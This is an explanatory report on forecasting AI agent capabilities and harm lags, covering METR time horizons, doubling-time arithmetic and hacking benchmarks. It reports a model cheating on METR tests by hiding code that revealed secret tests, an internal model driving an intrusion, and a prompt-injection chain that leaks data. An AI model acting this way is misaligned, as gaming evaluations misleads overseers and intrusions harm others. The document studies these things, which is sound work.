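# Forecasting when new AI agent capabilities arrive and how soon harms follow

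## What exactly is being forecast?

An AI agent is a computer program in which an AI model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code runner or an email account, without a person approving each step. Some forecasts give a date by which agents will be able to do a particular thing, such as keeping a small company's accounts or breaking into a guarded network. Others give a date by which someone will be harmed because agents can do it.

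Governments want such dates because they face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to those risks. A good forecast would ease the dilemma. But people who disagree about whether a capability came early or late often have different events in mind, so the terms need defining first.

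### From chatbot to agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Claude developer Anthropic, gives the example of an employee who returns from a business trip with photos of receipts. A chatbot can explain how to claim the money back, while an agent can file the claim for the employee.

The goal is to submit the receipts. The model first plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, pick a category, and enter the claim in the company's expense system. It then produces a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and specifies what to do with it. The surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next call. Then the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. A fixed script would fail here, but the agent can work out that it needs to find the cap and ask the employee whether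 it may fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. If the employee agrees, the agent reads the policy, revises the plan, and continues until the claims are submitted or it needs the employee again.

The model is only one part of an agent. Another is the scaffold, sometimes called the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools and manages the loop. The same model can do far more with a login to the expense system than in a bare chat window. This complicates forecasting because abilities belong to the whole system. A better scaffold or a larger token budget (the cap on how much text the model may read and write during a task) can create a new ability without a new model.

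People argued for years over what counts as an agent. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) recalls collecting 211 definitions from Twitter users before settling on a short one: a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) uses a similar test to find agents on office computers, and a script of a few dozen lines can pass it. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent works "with little to no human oversight". This is harder to apply because oversight comes in degrees, so the same program can be more of an agent for some users than for others. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks its user to approve every action unless the user changes the setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports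 that newer users let it run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, accept this and treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans and adapts on its own, and the more it acts directly instead of advising a person. They also asked an agent of the time to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington. It reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. In earlier tries, it had once reserved the right book at the wrong branch and once got both right.

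Long tasks are hard because each step is another chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time; at 99%, about 82%. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, as in the hotel example, so the formula underestimates how often they succeed. Even so, a small gain in reliability can turn an agent that mostly fails into one that mostly succeeds, so an ability can seem to arrive all at once.

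### Five dates and three lags

The library agent reserved a book in one of the three tries that Toner and colleagues describe, so whether it had that ability depends on the success rate required. A forecast of the first date, when an agent first succeeds in a laboratory, must therefore specify a success rate. Researchers usually choose 50% or 80%.

First release is the first day people outside the developer can use a model with the ability. Even this date can be unclear when the developer limits access. For example, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to a small set of cybersecurity partners in April 2026 and did not then plan to sell it generally.

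Wide use comes later, and a forecast of it also needs a numerical threshold, such as a share of firms or workers. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, the early adoption of those products, and the slower adaptation of everyone else. In that scheme, language models are the method, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals who build simple apps with the editor are early adopters.

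The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* distinguishes an "incident", which involves actual harm, from a "hazard", which involves only potential harm. Under this distinction, a near miss does not count as the first documented harm. The full definition of an incident, which beSpacific reproduces, covers cases where the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Because the definition includes development, a model that nobody outside its developer has used can still cause an incident.

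The date of common harm is the hardest of the five to determine, because it requires counting incidents rather than finding a single case. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on its frequency and severity remain limited.

An invented timeline illustrates the intervals between these dates. The ability is diverting a salary payment by breaking into payroll software.

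| Month | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In a developer's test, an agent diverts a payment in a mock payroll system | First success in a laboratory |
| 3 | The developer releases the model | First release |
| 7 | A thief uses it to divert a real salary; nobody notices | (Harm begins) |
| 9 | An auditor finds the theft and a newspaper reports it | First documented harm |
| 24 | Half of mid-sized firms let agents work in their payroll software | Wide use |
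| 30 | Police record a hundred such thefts a month | Common harm |

The deployment lag is the time from when an ability first exists in some model to when it is widely used, here 24 months. The harm lag is the time from the first demonstration of the ability to the first documented harm that depends on it, here nine months. The detection lag is the time from when a harm begins to when someone notices it, here the two months between the theft and the audit. Abilities can have a detection lag too. If the model could already divert payments a month before anyone ran the test, the developer was past a danger line for that month without knowing it.

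A long recorded harm lag can mean that the harm came late or that people noticed it late. If the auditor had taken a year to find the theft, the harm lag would have been 19 months, even though the thief was no slower. The first harm can also come before half the firms in the country adopt the ability, because a few criminals with access to it are enough to cause harm.

For misuse, then, how widely a capability is available matters more than how widely it is used. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the limited time between the most advanced models gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available, when defenders know what is coming and can prepare. The buffer runs out because a given level of ability gets cheaper to achieve. By Toner's account, an ability that needs a world-class computing cluster often needs only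 a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, add that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

Even after release, ordinary use can lag well behind what a model can do. In early 2026 Anthropic described a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while one outside test at the time put the company's Opus 4.5 model at a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The first figure measures the model's running time and the second measures human working time, so comparing them gives only suggestive evidence of an overhang.

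### Why harm can come before release

Many people count the harm lag from public release, since that is the date everyone knows. The lag can then be negative. In the payroll example, if the developer's own copy of the model had diverted a real salary in month 1 and the press had reported it in month 2, the lag from release would be minus one month.

Developers use their best models internally before releasing them, usually for weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had GPT-4 for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April. Internal models often have access to sensitive systems and code, and outsiders see little of what they do there. The harm can also be deliberate. *AI models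 can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that thieves could steal an unreleased model or employees could misuse one.

In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) reports that an internal-only research model was the main driver of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A forecast of the time from a model's release to harm could not have covered this intrusion, because the model had not been released.

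Measuring the lag from the first laboratory success avoids most of this problem. But if nobody has tested for an ability, the accident may be its first demonstration, and then the lag is zero.

### Three ways to make a forecast

One way to forecast a capability is to extend a measured trend. If a quantity is N today and doubles every d months, it will be N × 2^(t/d) after t months. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. These figures are too old to show where agents stand at the end of 2026, but they can illustrate the arithmetic. Tripling in twelve months means doubling about every seven and a half months. At that pace, half an hour becomes four hours after three doublings, in just under two years. If the doubling time shrinks to four months,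 the same growth takes one year. The method is easy to check, but it depends entirely on the pace holding. It also gives only the date when a measurement will reach some value, not the date when a harm will occur.

Another way is to ask people. Surveys question specialists, while forecasting tournaments are open to anyone, including superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. People can consider factors that benchmark trends leave out. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked interviewees whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research, and some raised commercial pressure to sell and the chance of leaks. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal and 20% expected public deployment. The share of people who expect an outcome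 doesn't give its probability, since each of them might be barely persuaded or nearly certain. A survey meant for forecasting therefore has to ask each person for a probability.

The remaining method is to model the steps from ability to harm. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) does this without numbers, tracing each risk from an element of the agent, through a way of failing, to a resulting hazard. For example, an agent that can search the web reads a malicious page, follows the instructions hidden in it, and leaks private data. A forecaster can then estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones happened. Suppose there is an 80% chance that agents can divert salaries by a certain date, a 50% chance that a thief then gets hold of one, a 50% chance that the thief tries, and a 25% chance that the attempt succeeds and comes to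 light. Multiplying these gives 5%. Listing the steps shows people where they disagree and shows defenders which step to block. But the estimate can be far too low, because the model covers only the routes its builder thought of. In practice, forecasters mix methods, and may take the first probability from a trend and the rest from a panel of experts.

### What makes a forecast gradable

A forecast can be graded only if it has a date, a threshold and a rule for deciding the outcome. "Agents will soon handle office work" has none of these, so it can never turn out wrong. "By 31 December 2027, a publicly released agent will complete at least 80% of the tasks in a named test, according to the test's maintainers" has all three. A careful forecaster would also specify which scaffold and token budget are allowed, how many attempts the agent gets, and what happens if the maintainers withdraw the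 test. A forecast of harm needs to name the register or judge that decides whether an incident happened, and state how much the agent must have contributed for it to count.

Many sensible statements about the future fail this standard. Bengio and colleagues write that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. This describes the uncertainty fairly, and a government can plan around it, but hardly any outcome would count against it because it gives no probabilities.

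Forecasts of dates usually come as a median and an interval. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that the event happens before the interval starts and a 10% chance that it happens after the interval ends or never happens. For example, a forecaster might give some ability a median of mid-2028 and an 80% interval from early 2027 to 2035. The interval extends further after the median than before it because many things can cause delays. A forecaster who sees more than a 10% chance that the event never happens cannot honestly give an end date. A panel's "median" is often the median of its members' medians, which hides how widely they vary.

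Judging a forecaster usually takes many forecasts. About eight in ten of their 80% intervals should contain the actual outcome. Since one in five should miss, a single miss is weak evidence against a forecaster, and a single hit is weak evidence of skill if the interval was twenty years wide. If two forecasters both hit about 80% of the time, the one with the narrower intervals knows more.

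## How fast is the length of task that agents can complete growing?

Most forecasts that extend a trend in agent ability use time horizons estimated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a human expert needs. By November 2026 the best models had a time horizon of about a work week, and time horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both numbers are less precise than they look, mostly because of how METR has to obtain them.

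### How METR gets a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes human experts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each attempt. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two experts take one hour and four hours, the task length is two hours. Where it has no reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took while checking the task.

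Next, an agent attempts each task six times, within limits on tokens and time. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for runs in which the agent cheated, and rescores those runs.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on short tasks to near zero on long ones. If t is the human time and H50 is the 50% time horizon, the predicted probability of success is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (ln t − ln H50)))

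When t equals H50, the exponent is zero and P is one half. The constant k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

H_p = H50 × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/k)

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the method, reports 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than the 50% ones. That implies a k of about 0.86. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would then have an 80% horizon of one hour and succeed on about 23% of twenty-hour tasks. On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be about a minute and a half. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

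The last step turns the scores of single models into a trend. METR takes the models that had the longest horizon when they came out, plots the logarithm of each horizon against the release date, and fits a straight line:

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H0 + t/d

This is the usual doubling formula, H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d), where H0 is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time.

The time a task takes a person is a good measure of its length because it predicts well whether an agent will complete it. METR's paper summary, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), suggests this is because agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step.

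A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the tasks it sometimes solved.

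The human in the comparison is also new to the work. Someone who already knows a company's code might need far less than two hours for the same job, so METR suggests picturing a new hire or a freelancer. The steps of a long task must depend on one another. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one.

Finally, the horizon applies only to the kind of task tested. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons on real research work inside AI companies are far shorter and grow far more slowly.

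### The measurements so far

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. By August there were signs that growth had sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

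In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks in its test from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the revised test, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 130.8 days (4.3 months), with an interval of 107 to 161 days. For the trend since 2024, the estimate fell from 109 days to 89.

Much of this change came from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This makes the trend steeper even though the models are the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It also had human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

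The table gives the January figures for five models, followed by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released soon afterwards. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its fits, so its current values differ slightly.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
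| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because the test was running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the Opus 4.6 figures in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and warns against taking the 12 hours literally. The test had 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours. By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

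To find where a logistic curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of the crossing. With few failures among the longest tasks, curves that cross at 12 hours and at 40 hours fit the data almost equally well. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. A higher score shows that a model has exceeded the range the suite can measure reliably, but gives little indication of how far.

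In June, cheating made the horizon even harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how many of the cheating runs METR caught and how it scored them.

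On 20 November, METR addressed the shortage of hard tasks by releasing *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Its main findings, as relayed from the news site The Information by *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), are that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task agents can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human completion times are still a weakness, since most of those in the new suite are estimates. The update also includes some tasks that call for judgment, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports much poorer results on these.

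METR's original chart showed a doubling every seven months, not every four as both news reports say. Four months is close to the later estimate of the pace since 2023. The November pace, a doubling every 3.6 months, is therefore nearly twice as fast as the one METR first published. But it is slightly slower than the doubling every 89 days that METR calculated in January for the period since 2024, so it does not prove that growth was still speeding up in late 2026.

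### Checking the formula against 2026

Suppose the best horizon was five hours in November 2025, about where METR had Claude Opus 4.5. The formula then gives these horizons for November 2026:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 12 months | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 16 hours |
| 4.3 months | 2.8 | 35 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 50 hours |

If a work week is 40 hours, and if the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is its 50% horizon, the horizon grew eightfold in a year, which is a doubling every four months. Extrapolating from the earlier trend of a doubling every seven months would have given less than half the horizon METR measured.

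This result doesn't show whether 4.3 or 3.6 months is the better estimate of the doubling time, because "about a work week" is a round number, the starting point might have been anywhere from three to 12 hours, and METR changed the tasks in between. METR dates models by their release, and Astra was already public when the update appeared, so the eightfold growth took somewhat less than a year and the pace was a little faster than one doubling every four months.

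A doubling time calculated over a shorter period is almost useless. Task length rose from five hours with Opus 4.5 to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, which implies a doubling every two months. Using the ends of the Opus 4.6 interval instead, the doubling time could be anything from three weeks to two and a half years.

Errors that change every time horizon by the same factor do not affect the doubling time. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, correcting them would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time the same. This helps explain why *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation it tried, while the horizons themselves moved much more. METR made a related point in March 2025: even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, the date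 at which agents reach a given level would shift by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each, or 12 months at 3.6 months each.

An error that affects only the long tasks is more serious. If estimators overstate how long multi-day tasks take humans, only the newest models' results are inflated, and the trend line becomes too steep. METR has few human completion times for these tasks, so the pace since early 2026 is less certain than the pace up to 2025, even though forecasters most want to extend the recent pace.

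A work year is about 2,000 hours, which is 5.6 doublings from 40 hours. Agents would reach tasks of that length in about 20 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 40 months if it is seven months.

### Could the growth speed up or level off?

METR bases its case for a constant doubling time on how well an exponential curve fits the data. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date.

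Kokotajlo (2025), commenting on the same results, expected growth to be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking perhaps 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time d, the next takes 0.9d, the one after that 0.81d, and infinitely many doublings take only 10d in total. With a first doubling of 4.3 months, the horizon would therefore become infinite after 43 months. An infinite horizon would mean that an agent could succeed at tasks of any length, so either the assumption fails before then or what agents can do changes greatly.

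Growth could instead level off. A curve with a ceiling looks exponential at first and flattens only as it nears the ceiling. METR rejects this shape for now because it has seen no slowdown, and because fitting only the early part of the curve can put the ceiling almost anywhere.

The table shows why data from a single year is not enough to tell which curve growth is following. All three curves start at five hours with an initial doubling time of about 4.3 months, and the 400-hour ceiling is arbitrary.

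| Months from start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Ceiling at 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 35 hours | 43 hours | 32 hours |
| 24 | 240 hours | 1,080 hours | 150 hours |
| 36 | 1,660 hours | 770,000 hours | 320 hours |

After one year, the gap between the highest and lowest curves is much smaller than the interval METR gave for Opus 4.6 alone. After two years, the highest is seven times the lowest, and a good test should distinguish them. After three years, the choice of curve affects the forecast far more than anything else does.

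Growth could also slow even if there is no ceiling. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post about the January revision, attributes the fast pace to reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. While this stage uses a small share of a company's computing power, the company can quickly multiply the amount it uses. Once the share is large, that amount can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power. The post therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase each year, so the slowdown had not clearly arrived by November 2026.

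Part of the disagreement about shape comes from the choice of scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. The reanalysis found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The early GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour, so the best models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025. That probably accounts for some of the fast growth in those years, but not for the growth since then, which has been beyond 30 minutes.

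Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, takes the objection further. Each extra degree on a thermometer represents the same amount of extra heat. No measure of AI ability has this property, so Lewis thinks there is no good way to determine whether ability itself grows exponentially. The objection is sound, but it matters less for a forecast about hours. A forecaster can extend the trend in task length to estimate when agents will complete 200-hour tasks, without claiming that each doubling is an equal gain in ability. The forecaster does need a reason to expect the trend to continue, and that depends on what has been driving it.

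### What could bend the curve

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a model's ability as the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency with which its developer's methods use that power. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so a shortage of chips would slow growth in ability unless methods improved fast enough to compensate. Faster improvement in methods could also speed up that growth without more chips.

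Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in model abilities in recent years. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. A chip shortage could therefore slow progress in algorithms too, after a delay.

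The post includes Anthropic's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Companies rarely publish these records, though OpenAI had released its own a month earlier.

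In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's data for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. Until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. The fitted trend breaks in February 2026, after which the loss fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

If better methods caused the break and methods keep improving, the curve of time horizons might bend upward as well. But OpenAI may just have been catching up. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that the company had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model it finished around March 2026 then combined two years of delayed research, and larger training runs followed. On this account, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. A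 few models from less than a year are too little evidence to rule out this explanation.

Two broader indexes that combine many tests, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI, also stayed on trend despite the sharp drop in loss. METR suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Writing thousands of words of reasoning before answering can improve a model's test results, but pretraining loss does not measure that benefit. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

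Pretraining loss is a poor measure of what an agent can do because it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan makes this point about using loss to set limits on AI development. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. On METR's January suite, GPT-4o had a time horizon of about five minutes, while o3's was about two hours, more than twenty times as long.

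Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. A program can check METR's original tasks, so the doubling time may depend a good deal on which skills companies have chosen to train.

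AI systems that do AI research could have a larger effect than any of this, because better models would help build better models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how far this had gone at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check how much of the speed-up came from AI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

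Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to produce such a speed-up. Suppose ability grows at rate c from computing power and rate a from better methods. If c stays the same, a must be multiplied by 2 + c/a to double the total rate, c + a. This factor is between 2.5 and 3 if methods contribute between one and two times as much as computing power. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for some uncertainty.

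Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods depends on the square root of each, and tripling it through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes a 4 to 9 times increase in labour. Because researchers find the easy improvements first, Cotra raises the estimate for today to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

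The close match is weaker support than it seems, because the same formula gives a labour factor of only about 2 to 2.5 at the low end of METR's interval, a speed-up of 1.3, and 16 to 25 at the high end. But Cotra's model still shows that a feedback loop does not automatically lead to runaway growth. As improvements get harder to find, the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. If it stayed at tenfold, progress would slow down again. Growth becomes faster than exponential only if each new model adds more help than is needed to offset the increasing difficulty.

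In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer doubts that AI agents doing research explain any of the speed-up. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited AI agents with that speed-up, because they were too weak at the time. Anthropic's models had a similar twofold speed-up in late 2025, which may have come from the same change in training a year later. Each company sped up once, so the industry as a whole is not moving at four times its original pace.

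Anthropic's progress should continue in 2027 along its new, steeper line if nostalgebraist is right, but the line should keep getting steeper if AI research is compounding.

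## Do hacking, web use and other agent skills arrive on the same schedule?

METR measures time horizons mainly on programming tasks, so they do not directly show when agents will be able to break into a network or fill in web forms. Researchers have since applied the same method to other skills and found that most improve at a similar pace, but from very different levels. Hacking was close behind programming in early 2026. Operating a computer through its screen was about two years behind programming in early 2025.

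### Hacking on a fixed token budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, keeps its own series of time horizons for hacking. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes a person 12 hours.

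AISI focuses on the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter threshold than METR's usual 50%. It also allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. A 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes in a year at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second.

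The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and it is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software results for the same period. But the next two models AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

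By then the suite also had few hard tasks left. Only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt.

AISI could measure the models' real ability more accurately by removing the token cap, but it could not then calculate a horizon, because without the cap the models succeed at nearly every task, including the one long task that GPT-5.5 had failed.

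Fitting the logistic curve means choosing the value of H50 that makes the observed results most probable. If an agent completes every task, a higher H50 always makes those results more probable. A horizon of 100 hours fits better than one of 50, and 1,000 hours fits better still, so no finite value is best. A few failures do not solve this if they are as common on short tasks as on long ones, because the fitted curve is then flat.

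The token cap produces enough failures to fit a curve, but some of them occur because the model ran out of tokens, not because it lacked the skill. AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets, so the cap probably shortens the newest models' measured horizons most, which would make growth look slower than it is.

### Other estimates of hacking ability

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, mid-2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months and was six minutes for the best models of the time.

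Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a larger study in 2026 with help from ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019, but 5.7 months since 2024. In the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours.

Six minutes to three hours is a thirtyfold increase, or about five doublings, but at the pace either study found, there was time for fewer than two between mid-2025 and early 2026. Most of the difference must therefore come from the researchers' methods. Peters gave each model only one attempt at each task, a limitation that *extending cyber task horizons* (2025) acknowledges, and Lyptus used a different mix of tasks. The studies' estimates of the level of hacking ability differ widely, but their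 doubling times for recent years are within a month or so of each other and of AISI's.

The level also depends on how much an attacker is willing to spend. Lyptus first allowed two million tokens per task, then reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with ten million. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.8 doublings, equal to ten months of progress at the pace Lyptus found. Part of the gain may be luck, since Lyptus retried only the failed tasks.

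METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon on programming tasks at about 12 hours, nearly four times its horizon on hacking tasks in the Lyptus study. At recent rates, horizons take eight to 11 months to grow that much. But METR's interval for the model started at 5.3 hours, and GPT-5.3 Codex reached 10.5 hours on hacking tasks when given a larger budget. Hacking may therefore have been less than a year behind programming, or not behind at all.

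### Breaking into simulated companies

A real attack requires many steps in the right order. To test whether an agent can carry them out, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that the agent must work through alone. In the range called The Last Ones, the agent has to steal data from a company's protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists 32 steps for this range, grouped into nine milestones, and reports budgets of up to 100 million tokens. In both The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the other early range, the agent starts with access to a small network that nobody is defending.

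| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
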